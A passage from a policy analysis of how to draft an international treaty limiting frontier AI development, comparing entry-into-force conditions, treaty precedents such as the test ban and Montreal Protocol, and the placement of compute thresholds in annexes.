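Drafters can also include methods that aren't ready. Under the 1997 protocol, countries agree to let IAEA inspectors collect environmental samples over wide areas once the agency's board approves the technique and the procedures. An AI agreement could treat network taps the same way. Governments would accept the taps when they sign and allow their use after joint tests. The tests might never finish, though. More than twenty years after the protocol, the IAEA's board still hadn't approved wide-area sampling.

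## Choosing the parties and the conditions for entry into force

Inspectors can enter a data centre only if the government there has accepted the agreement. A drafter therefore has to decide which governments matter most, and how many must ratify before the agreement binds any of them. Both decisions depend on who leads in AI, which may change between drafting and signing.

### The founding pair in the MIRI draft

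Scher and colleagues justify giving the United States and China the founding seats and vetoes on the Executive Council with a 2025 estimate. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped, the next closest competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They expect almost every other country to follow the two leaders. The Council can admit new members, or invite other parties to join its debates without a vote.

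The notes to the draft say that it takes no position on who should join the Council. But some of its articles name the United States and China, and these would stay the same if the Council grew. A medium-sized training run in any member country needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and the technical body must pass everything it learns to those two governments. If Britain joined the Council, it would gain a veto over policy but no inspector at the site and no right to the same data. Replacing the country names with "two inspectors chosen by the Council" would solve this.

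Taiwan is a harder case because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China doesn't accept that it is a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan isn't a party, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

That precedent is weaker than it looks. The agreement dates from December 1971, weeks after Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations, and it continued commitments that Taiwan had made while many governments still recognised it. An AI arrangement would have no earlier commitments to continue, and Beijing would hold a veto in the Security Council. Taiwan's chip factories are also central to any AI agreement, whereas its nuclear industry was never important to the rest of the world.

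The draft's wording also creates a problem for Taiwan. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips, and the means of making them, that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and non-parties lose access. Read literally, that would forbid Taiwan, as a non-party, from running the factories that most need supervision under the agreement. Drafters should write the exception now, in wording that doesn't call Taiwan a state. Xi Jinping raised Taiwan with Donald Trump again when they met in November 2026, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), so nobody should expect to settle the issue quickly in a crisis.

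### How the picture looked in late 2026

The estimate of China's position has held up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, close to the six months in the MIRI draft. The estimate for other countries is more doubtful, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models. A country that doesn't sign can download one, so it wouldn't be starting two years behind, though it might lack the chips to go much further.

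The leading companies have changed more than the leading countries. Neither DeepSeek nor Elon Musk's xAI existed at the start of 2023, and xAI has since become part of SpaceX. These changes hardly affect a treaty between states, because every company has to operate in some state's territory, whoever owns it. They matter more for the White House accord of September 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no Chinese developer signed it. Neither the 2023 treaty nor the MIRI draft provides for companies to sign.

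As the MIRI draft predicted, Washington and Beijing are dealing with each other directly. During Xi's state visit in September they agreed to hold regular talks on AI risks, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the first round took place within the two countries' trade consultations, a setting the drafters hadn't expected. The same officials therefore bargain over AI risk, tariffs and chip exports. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

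So far the content is thin. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the aims as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents. None of these aims limits training. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Trump also favoured minimal safeguards, but when a reporter asked what they would be, he said that he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* adds that Vladimir Putin joined them for a three-way meeting. Neither draft included a role for Russia.

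The two governments set 27 November for the next round of the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report published a few days earlier by the Taiwanese outlet UDN. Whether they met that day is unconfirmed.

Other countries want something broader. In September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They asked for mandatory testing, shared reports of serious incidents, and a possible UN body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross certain thresholds. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian opinion article, lists Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. The United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the UK did not sign. The same week, Trump told the UN that he rejected any international scheme to govern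 AI (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026).

The 2023 treaty, which is under the UN Secretary-General and open to every country, fits this call much better than the MIRI draft does. It also fits China's public position better. When a journalist asked whether the dialogue with Washington was enough, a Chinese spokesman answered that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China gives up little by saying this while the United States refuses to take part.

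### A treaty between two blocs, one of which disappeared

In November 1990 the 16 members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It limited heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each group could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

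Negotiations began in March 1989 with seven Warsaw Pact members, but East Germany ceased to exist six weeks before the signing. The Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union in December. The treaty still wasn't in force, because every signatory had to ratify it first, and the most important eastern signatory no longer existed.

The treaty survived partly because its drafters had defined the eastern group as the countries that signed the Warsaw Treaty of 1955, and had listed them, so the group still existed in law after the alliance dissolved. The governments also still wanted the limits. In May 1992 eight former Soviet republics met in Tashkent and divided the Soviet quota among themselves. The parties applied the treaty provisionally from July, and it entered into force in November. By the end of 1995 they had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

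The bloc limits made less and less sense, though. In 1999 Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO while the treaty still counted them in the same group as Russia. That November, 30 countries signed an adapted version with a limit for each country instead of each bloc. It could take effect only if all 30 ratified it, but NATO governments refused to until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine approved it. Russia suspended the original treaty in 2007 and left it in November 2023, when NATO's members suspended it too.

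The parties updated an outdated list within a year when they wanted the treaty, but failed to do so in 24 years when they were quarrelling about something else. The MIRI draft is safer in one respect, since neither the United States nor China is likely to dissolve. The more likely problem is that a third country becomes important and the existing members don't want to share their seats.

### The list of 44 in the nuclear test ban

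The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Article XIV brings it into force 180 days after ratification by all 44 countries listed in Annex 2. These are the countries that took part in the 1996 negotiations and had a nuclear power or research reactor according to the IAEA.

Britain, China and Russia wanted a condition that would include India, Pakistan and Israel, which had nuclear weapons or were close to having them and were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A test based on reactors included them without singling them out. It also included countries such as Peru and Bangladesh, which had only research reactors. The list included Zaire, which changed its name eight months later, but omitted Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had carried out hundreds of tests.

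India objected to a clause in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that put pressure on it to join, and it also wanted the nuclear powers to promise disarmament by a fixed date. India blocked the text at the negotiating conference, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, pointing out that the United States had never ratified.

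Thirty years after it opened, the treaty is still not in force. Nearly 180 countries have ratified it, but nine of the 44 are missing: the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. If each of the 44 had an independent 98% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 0.98^44, or about 41%. The real chance was far lower, because several of these governments were waiting for one another.

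Although the treaty is not in force, its signatories have paid for a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests, and most governments have behaved as though the ban applied. But nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. An AI agreement that depends on inspectors inside data centres would lose much more from a similar delay.

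Both the 44-country list and the MIRI draft are meant to include the countries that could do the most harm. The MIRI draft's list of two is much easier to complete than a list of 44, but it still lets either country keep the agreement from entering into force for everyone else.

### Other ways to write the condition

| Condition | Example | What happened | What a long wait does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
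| Every listed country must ratify | Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Not in force after 30 years | The list describes the year of drafting |
| Every listed country, but ratifiers may waive this among themselves | Treaty of Tlatelolco, 1967, a nuclear-weapon ban for Latin America | In force for 11 countries by 1969, with Cuba the last to ratify in 2002 | The list goes out of date, but an absent country can't stop the others |
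| A number of countries | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | In force in 2021 after 50 ratifications, none by a nuclear-armed country | Very little |
| A share of the activity | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | In force in 2005, after Russia ratified | It depends on when officials measure the shares |
| Provisional application | General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, 1947 | Governments applied it provisionally for 47 years | Very little, but governments can stop easily |

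The simplest condition for entry into force is a minimum number of countries, which is also the condition least likely to go out of date. Miotti's 2023 treaty needs only two. If those were Malta and Fiji, the treaty would exist legally and have a first review meeting, but it would have no influence over AI. A higher number can create useful pressure when the important countries are already close to joining. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, and the 65th set its entry into force for 29 April 1997. The US Senate approved the convention five days before that date, partly because the United States would otherwise have had no say in setting up the inspectorate.

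Provisional application means that governments follow some or all of a treaty before it enters into force. Article 25 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this. Provisional application would be attractive in a crisis because an American president can't ratify a treaty until two-thirds of the Senate approves it. The president could provisionally apply only the provisions that existing law allows, which might include incident reporting but probably not a ban on private training runs. A government can end provisional application by announcing that it won't become a party.

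#### A share of the world's AI computing capacity

A condition based on shares looks better suited to AI because it depends on where the activity takes place, without listing specific countries. For example, an agreement could enter into force once countries with at least 80% of the world's AI computing capacity have ratified it.

Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their data and China about 15%, which leaves 10% for everyone else. The data covered only 10–20% of the world's total, so these shares are rough. The table projects them three years ahead in two scenarios. In each, capacity triples every year in one place and doubles everywhere else.

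| | United States | China | Everyone else | United States and China together | Everyone except China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 estimate | 75% | 15% | 10% | 90% | 85% |
| After three years, if everyone else's capacity triples yearly | 61% | 12% | 27% | 73% | 88% |
| After three years, if China's capacity triples yearly | 55% | 37% | 7% | 93% | 63% |

With the 2025 shares, the United States could bring the agreement into force with China alone, or with everyone else and without China. If everyone else's capacity grows fastest, the United States and China together no longer reach 80%, but a group without China still does. If China's capacity grows fastest, the agreement cannot enter into force without China. Which countries can block the agreement therefore depends on whose capacity grows fastest, even though the threshold stays at 80%. The United States can block it alone in all three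 cases.

A drafter could raise the figure to 90%, which would require both leaders in all three cases. But in the case where everyone else holds 27%, a few medium-sized countries could then together delay the agreement.

Countries' shares can also change after governments start ratifying. A 2004 convention on ships' ballast water needed ratification by countries with 35% of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. Because fleets kept changing, officials had to recalculate the total, which stayed slightly below 35% until Finland joined in September 2016. The Kyoto Protocol avoided this by using emissions from 1990, but it needed ratification by industrialised countries with 55% of that group's emissions, and the United States, with 36%, refused. The others had 64%, including Russia's 17%, so Russia could block the protocol alone, although no clause gave it a veto. Russia ratified after the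 EU backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

AI capacity is harder to measure than ships or emissions. Owners keep it secret, and smugglers have taken many chips into China. If an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese company, it isn't obvious which country's share it belongs to. The American remote-access rules of November 2026 exist because chips in one country can serve users in another.

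A drafter in 2026 could let the shares move during the waiting period and fix them when governments start signing:

> This agreement shall enter into force 30 days after ratification by every state that had more than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity on the day the agreement opened for signature, according to the attached table. States that have ratified may waive this condition among themselves. From signature, each state shall apply Articles V and XI provisionally, as far as its laws allow.

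Negotiators would fill in the table at the end, using the best estimates available. On the shares above, the clause would require the United States and China in every case, along with any other country that had passed 10% by then. Articles V and XI of the MIRI draft cover the chip register and requests for clarification, which are useful even before a ban applies. The waiver would let willing countries go ahead without a superpower. That would be risky for a treaty meant to halt AI development, since the absent country could continue, but each government would decide for itself whether to take that risk.

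### Why "fundamental change of circumstances" is a poor safety valve

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention gives drafters limited reassurance about obsolescence. It lets a party leave a treaty when circumstances have changed fundamentally, but only under strict conditions. The change must concern circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty and that were an essential basis of their consent. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform.

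Courts rarely accept the argument that changed circumstances justify ending or suspending a treaty. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build dams on the Danube. Hungary later abandoned the project, arguing that communism had ended, the dams had become less profitable and people knew more about environmental damage. The International Court of Justice rejected this in 1997, holding that the new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen and that the treaty had clauses designed to accommodate change. The European Court of Justice did accept the argument in 1998, for the EU's suspension of trade concessions to Yugoslavia, which was breaking up in a war.

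Parties to an AI agreement would struggle to meet this test, especially if its drafters had prepared carefully for change. According to Finke, one likely trigger is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members. The MIRI draft provides for this with export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, force, so its parties could hardly say that they hadn't foreseen it. They couldn't easily plead a breakthrough in training methods either, because Scher and colleagues discuss such breakthroughs in their commentary.

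Article 62 also doesn't cover the waiting period, because it applies only to changes since the parties concluded the treaty. If they sign a 2025 text in 2029, changes during those four years don't count, even if they made the whole text obsolete.

Even when the argument succeeds, it can only end or suspend obligations, not lower a threshold or add a country to a council. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, although it accepts many of its rules as customary law. Under the MIRI draft, a dispute would go to the Executive Council, where the country that wanted to leave might hold a veto.

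It is more honest to include an ordinary withdrawal clause. Without one, as Finke explains, a party can normally leave only if every other party agrees, or if it can show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started building a data centre large enough to catch up, the members should have time to stay ahead. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28% had a notice period of four months or less. Because construction may get faster, the clause should state the reason for the four months so that negotiators can check the figure before they sign.

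## Dividing the text between a fixed body and annexes

Drafters can put lasting provisions in the body, the main articles that parties can change only with difficulty, and details in annexes, which can have an easier procedure for change. The right to withdraw, for example, should last as long as the agreement, but the number of months in the withdrawal clause may be wrong within a few years. Negotiators who use an old draft then know where to look for outdated material and can leave most of the articles alone. But drafters can also use an annex to avoid a question they can't answer, which leaves negotiators to deal with it during a crisis.

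### Three ways to separate duties from details

In a framework convention, states agree on general duties and institutions and leave specific limits to later treaties called protocols. The best-known success concerns the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the early 1980s many governments suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in most spray cans, while the European Community wanted to cap production capacity. Each side proposed roughly what it had already done at home. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore contained no limits on CFCs. Its parties promised to cooperate on research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures", and the conference asked the UN Environment Programme to continue the talks, aiming for a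 protocol in 1987.

Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, backed international limits. In September 1987, thirty months after Vienna, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrialised countries would halve their consumption of five CFCs by 1999. The Protocol lists the chemicals in an annex, and the parties have since added more annexes, so it now covers nearly 100 substances.

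The Vienna Convention wasn't yet in force when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, so its legal duties can't explain the success. It gave the same officials a schedule of meetings and an agreed place to put limits once the evidence and the industry had changed. Without such changes, this method of adding limits later can stall. The 1992 climate convention used the same method, but the United States never ratified its 1997 Kyoto Protocol and global emissions kept rising. Scher and colleagues cite another such treaty, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, because its parties added a protocol against blinding laser weapons. Those parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, but the first eleven years of talks produced no protocol.

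An AI emergency won't leave thirty months for the second step. A framework would help only if states adopted it before the crisis and someone drafted the protocols in the meantime. The Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024, and the United States, the UK and the EU signed it. But it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, it exempts national security, and China is not a signatory, so it would be poorly suited to limits on training.

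Negotiators can also put everything in one treaty with technical annexes. The Chemical Weapons Convention has annexes on chemicals, verification and confidentiality, and the verification annex is much longer than the articles. Its negotiators finished all three annexes before any country signed, and these bind the parties as firmly as the articles do.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has only eleven articles and leaves the details of inspection to other documents. One article requires each country without nuclear weapons to conclude a separate safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and further documents cover individual nuclear sites. This let the IAEA's board improve inspections without reopening the treaty after Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme was discovered, but the deadline for concluding a safeguards agreement is hard to enforce. North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985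 and should have had its agreement in force within 18 months. It took until April 1992, partly because the IAEA had first sent the wrong form, and in the meantime North Korea ran an uninspected reactor that could make plutonium for bombs.

The AI drafts borrow from all of these. Scher and colleagues wrote one text but expect governments to split its contents across several agreements, as they did with nuclear weapons. They also describe a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures and builds up to the full halt. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves its threshold to the AI safety institutes, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves inspections to the IAEA.

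### Chatham House's three conditions

Wilkinson and colleagues set three conditions for an off-the-shelf text. First, states must settle its core architecture, meaning its scope and function. This requires them to agree at the first-draft stage on the main obligations, the wording, the means of implementation and, in general terms, how to handle compliance. Second, the text must be modular, so that governments can choose the sector, actors and institutions that fit the crisis and adjust the text afterwards. Third, the people who implement it must be ready to use existing enforcement mechanisms, alone or alongside new ones.

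These conditions conflict. Scope belongs in the fixed core, but the sector and the actors are among the menu options. The agreement needs to bind banks if AI trading programs freeze the financial markets, but AI developers and data centre owners if a laboratory loses control of a model. The duties common to both cases are to report, consult and admit inspectors, so a core that fits every crisis would be close to a framework convention. MIRI's core fits only some crises because it limits training.

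The first condition also needs agreement that, by Wilkinson and colleagues' account, the leading states won't give. They suggest separating consensus on a text from the commitment to sign it. Before the Kigali Amendment, countries held informal discussions alongside the official negotiations, where they could try out ideas without taking a formal position, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI could host similar discussions. These might settle the wording of reporting duties, but they seem much less likely to settle a ban on large training runs, because officials who agree on the text of a ban have conceded that a ban is worth discussing. Researchers can finish an architecture on their own, as MIRI's staff did, but settling it requires agreement from states.

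Relying on existing enforcement bodies is hardest. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that most international institutions lack the means to constrain powerful states and AI companies. Some modules do fit existing bodies. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. But no international body inspects data centres for forbidden training, so an agreement to halt AI development would have to create its central institution, with help from customs officers, export-control agencies and safety institutes.

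Existing institutions change during the waiting period as well. In 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A 2024 draft that gave duties to either by name would already need editing. The fixed body of an agreement should therefore describe the job, such as "a public institution able to test advanced models", and an annex should name the institution that does it in each country.

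### A test for each clause

These conditions don't tell a drafter where a particular clause should go. Three questions can settle most cases:

1. How soon will the clause be wrong?
2. What happens if it is?
3. Would a party refuse to sign without it in the body?

A clause that should stay right for decades can go in the body. A clause that will soon be wrong belongs in an annex, unless some government insists on putting it in the body, where it is harder to change. In that case the drafter should split it, with the promise in the body and the figure or method in the annex. How much care an annex needs depends on what happens when a clause in it becomes outdated. If the outdated clause would allow dangerous work, the annex needs a fallback in case nobody updates it. If it would only block harmless work, the update can wait for an ordinary review.

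The table applies the test to ten provisions of the MIRI draft. The dates are estimates, and the fourth column is a guess about what Washington and Beijing would demand.

| Provision | How soon will it be wrong? | What happens if it is? | Would a party insist on it in the body? | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on building superintelligence (Article I) | Not for decades | The agreement loses its purpose | Yes | Body |
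| Ban on training above 10^24 FLOP (Article IV) | 1–2 years | Developers may build what the ban was meant to stop | Yes, because it decides what companies give up | Duty in the body, figure in an annex |
| Limit of 16 H100s outside supervised sites (Articles II and V) | 1–2 years | Secret training gets easier | Probably not | Same annex as the training limit |
| List of approved training techniques (Article IV) | Months | Harmless work stops | No | Annex |
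| American and Chinese inspectors approve medium-sized runs (Article IV) | When a third country becomes important | That country may stay out | Yes, both | Body, with a way to add countries |
| 120 days to declare chip clusters (Article V) | A few years, as chips multiply | Honest governments miss the deadline | Probably not | Annex |
| Chip factories and equipment to monitor (Article VI) | 1–3 years | New chips escape tracking | Probably not | Annex |
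| Methods of checking what chips are doing (Article VII) | 1–3 years | Forbidden training passes as permitted work | Yes, on what inspectors may see | Access and secrecy in the body, methods in an annex |
| At most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country (Article X) | Slowly | Inspectors can't follow up every suspicion | Yes | Body |
| Sabotage or force as a last resort (Article XII) | Slowly | Governments strike wrongly, or too late | Yes | Body |

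The training limit is the hardest provision to place because it goes out of date quickly and matters to everyone. Scher and colleagues point out that arms treaties often contain numbers, such as the 150 kilotons of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty or START I's cap of 6,000 deployed warheads. Those numbers could safely stay in the treaties because a kiloton meant the same in 1990 as in 1974. A number that measures the danger directly can go in the body, but a fixed FLOP limit permits more capable models every year, so its figure belongs in an annex. The body should state the figure's purpose, such as keeping new models no more capable than a named group of existing ones.

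Figures that depend on each other should go in the same annex, preferably linked by a formula. The number of unsupervised chips a party may allow is N = T / (s × t), where T is the training limit, s is the speed of one H100 and t is the time a cheat would need to reach the limit. The draft's figures give N = 16. If the annex contained the formula, lowering T would automatically lower N.

Scher and colleagues consider a staged alternative to the 120 days. Governments would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, then those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and so on. The right schedule depends on how many chips and inspectors exist when the agreement takes effect, which nobody can know now.

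The MIRI draft does nearly the opposite of what the table recommends. Its articles contain numbers that will date quickly, while at least seven bracketed notes refer to unwritten annexes, which would cover matters such as the precise definition of an AI chip and how to monitor chip factories. Scher and colleagues expect a real agreement to leave such numbers out, but they kept their best guesses in the articles "to help it feel more concrete". That was a good reason, because critics need figures to calculate whether a plan would work. But a dated annex, published with the draft and explaining each number, would be just as concrete, and a negotiator reading it in 2029 would see that the figures need checking before they are copied.

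The numbers are already partly like annex material, since the draft lets its technical body change them without a formal amendment. But the article on revising the agreement doesn't mention annexes, so it is unclear who would adopt the missing ones. In the web version of *If Anyone Builds It*, a conference of all the parties adopts annexes on the council's recommendation, but the MIRI draft has no such conference.

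### The pandemic agreement's missing annex

The main objection to annexes is that they let governments approve the articles they already agree on and postpone the hard question by passing it to a committee as if it were technical. The World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025 after about three years of talks, is a recent test of this objection.

WHO member states left one subject of the pandemic agreement, pathogen access and benefit-sharing, for an annex. Countries that detect a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and its genetic sequence, and the companies that use them would share the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. Many poorer countries want this exchange more than anything else in the agreement, since rich countries bought up most of the early COVID-19 vaccines. No country can sign or ratify the agreement until the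 annex is finished, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), which reprints a WHO statement. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it enters into force.

The working group on the annex first met in July 2025. It hadn't finished by the May 2026 World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of member states, so it asked for up to another year. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that governments were still divided after the July 2026 round. Developed countries wanted companies to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, which would make it very hard to establish who owed vaccines to whom. Governments also disagreed about whether users should have to sign enforceable contracts.

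In September governments were still discussing what the term "pathogen with pandemic potential" covers. The draft definition covered any pathogen that could spread steadily between people and cause a pandemic emergency, but governments hadn't decided whether to add a list of examples or exclude influenza. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, that they also hadn't agreed on the laboratories, the databases or the advisory group. Delegates told the network that positions were converging, and some saw no reason to rush given the high stakes.

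The ninth round ran from 2 to 13 November 2026. At its opening, Algeria, speaking for the African countries, insisted that access and benefits stand "on an equal footing" and warned that providers of pathogens wouldn't trust a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). By the end, negotiators claimed significant progress on both access and benefits and planned three more sessions for January, February and March (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026). They aim to finish in time for the Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The claim of progress is weak evidence that they will, because officials also reported real progress in May and meaningful progress in July.

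So the objection holds in this case. Eighteen months after its adoption, the agreement had no annex, no signatures and no legal force. Even if governments finish on time, the postponed question will have taken them two years, about two-thirds as long as the rest of the agreement. The current Ebola epidemic in Congo has not hurried them, though Ebola threatens far fewer countries than COVID-19 did. Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), which ran under a headline about the epidemic, reported the WHO director's appeal to finish the work.

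Postponement did keep governments from reopening the other articles while they argued about this one. Applying the sorting test would have revealed the problem, because many countries would obviously refuse to sign without the exchange of access for benefits. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention also put difficult matters in annexes, but they finished them before the treaty opened for signature. The trouble comes from leaving an annex empty, especially one meant to contain half of a bargain.

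Article VII is the clause in the MIRI draft most like this one. Two governments could easily agree to "continuous on-site verification" and find out afterwards that one meant inspectors beside the servers and the other meant a power meter at the gate. Neither would want to open its data centres while the other side's duties were undefined, for much the same reason Algeria gave.

### Default annexes and ready variants

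At the opening of the November round, the WHO's director, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told negotiators that the system didn't need to be perfect for all time. According to Cullinan, he asked for one that works, is fair and can become stronger with experience. Drafters of an AI agreement can follow this advice by writing a default annex that applies from the first day until the parties replace it.

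The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 has a similar default. Its negotiators couldn't agree on a single court for disputes, so each country may choose among four procedures. If two countries haven't chosen the same one, their dispute goes to arbitration under Annex VII. In 2013 the Philippines used this rule against China over the South China Sea. China refused to take part, but the tribunal ruled largely for the Philippines in 2016, and China rejected the ruling. The default made a ruling possible without any new agreement, but it couldn't make a powerful country comply.

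A default would also have helped with North Korea. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty had applied a standard set of safeguards to every new member until it concluded its own agreement, inspectors would have had a legal right to visit the reactor from the start. North Korea might then have refused to join.

A party that likes the default has little reason to negotiate a replacement, so the default should be uncomfortable for any party able to block one. Some participants in the pandemic talks believe that manufacturers may get genetic sequences even without an annex. If so, countries with large drug companies lose less from delay than countries waiting for vaccines. Pakistan's delegate answered that finding a sequence somewhere isn't the same as timely, lawful and traceable access.

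The MIRI draft contains some very uncomfortable defaults, perhaps not all of them intended. Chip factories and data centres must stop work that inspectors can't track or check, and an empty list of approved techniques forbids every medium-sized training run. If governments adopted the text now with its annexes blank, much of the world's production of AI chips might have to stop until the technical body approved a way to track them. That would encourage everyone to finish the annexes quickly, but it would also give governments a strong reason not to sign, or to sign and ignore the rule.

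A filled-in default for the training limit could be milder and still protect against a long wait:

> Annex 1 sets the limit on training runs. Until the parties replace it, the limit is 10^24 FLOP, divided by three for each full year since November 2025. No group of chips outside a declared facility may be large enough to reach this limit within two years at full speed.

By late 2028 this schedule would bring the chip allowance below one H100, a limit no inspector could enforce. The annex would therefore need a minimum, such as one H100, and governments would have to accept that secret training had become easier.

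Drafters can also prepare several versions of an annex. For the checks on chip use, one version might rely on foreign inspectors inside data centres, another on sensors that both sides built together, and a third on switching off most chips until one of these methods becomes possible. Negotiators could choose the version that suited the crisis and the technology of the day. Four annexes with three versions each are only 12 documents, but negotiators could combine them in 81 ways, and somebody has to check beforehand which combinations work.

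Ready-made variants help when nobody knows which situation will arise, but much less when the parties already know what they want and disagree. Governments have had plenty of options for the pandemic annex and still haven't chosen. The African countries have proposed a "federated" model, in which samples and data stay with countries or regions. A manufacturer would accept an access agreement with the country or regional centre and sign a contract with WHO on sharing benefits. The working group also asked WHO's secretariat for papers on a coordinated network of laboratories and on databases that WHO could recognise.

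Annexes are also useless if the articles promise too little. In the 1992 climate convention, rich countries accepted only an aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and by then American emissions were more than a tenth higher. Wilkinson and colleagues complain that the Pandemic Agreement's guidance on fair access to vaccines and on long-term funding is either missing or non-binding. A drafter can check for this weakness by crossing out every annex and asking what governments would have to do once the agreement took effect. Under the Vienna Convention, they would have had to cooperate on research and share information.

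The MIRI draft easily passes this check because its numbers are in the articles. Governments would have to immediately stop training runs above 10^24 FLOP and declare their chips within 120 days. If drafters followed the sorting test and moved those figures into an annex, and a hurried conference adopted only the articles, little would remain except a promise not to build superintelligence, which every AI company could claim to be keeping. The body should therefore state that the default annex is part of the agreement, so that a government can't ratify the ban without also ratifying the annex's figures.

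## Giving someone the power to change the text after adoption

Putting a number in an annex helps only if someone has the power to change it and can do so before the old number causes harm. The methods for changing it range from amendments that every country must ratify to the emergency power in the MIRI draft, which can take effect the same day. The easiest way to compare them is to apply each one to the same event.

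Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and researchers then find a method that cuts the computation needed for a given ability sevenfold. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer brought a gain of about that size. A lawful run of 10^24 FLOP now achieves what previously took 7×10^24 FLOP, more than the developers of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B used. To restore the old limit on ability, the parties must lower the threshold to about 1.4×10^23 FLOP and cut the number of unsupervised H100s allowed from 16 to two.

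Whoever can lower the limit has very little time, because a thousand H100s running at full speed finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in twelve days, and lowering the limit afterwards doesn't undo the training. The comparison below assumes that governments hear of the discovery at once and propose the new limit the same day, but a company might prefer to keep its method secret. The MIRI draft would have each country set up a secure channel for researchers to report restricted discoveries they make by accident, which only works if researchers use it.

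### Amendments and review conferences

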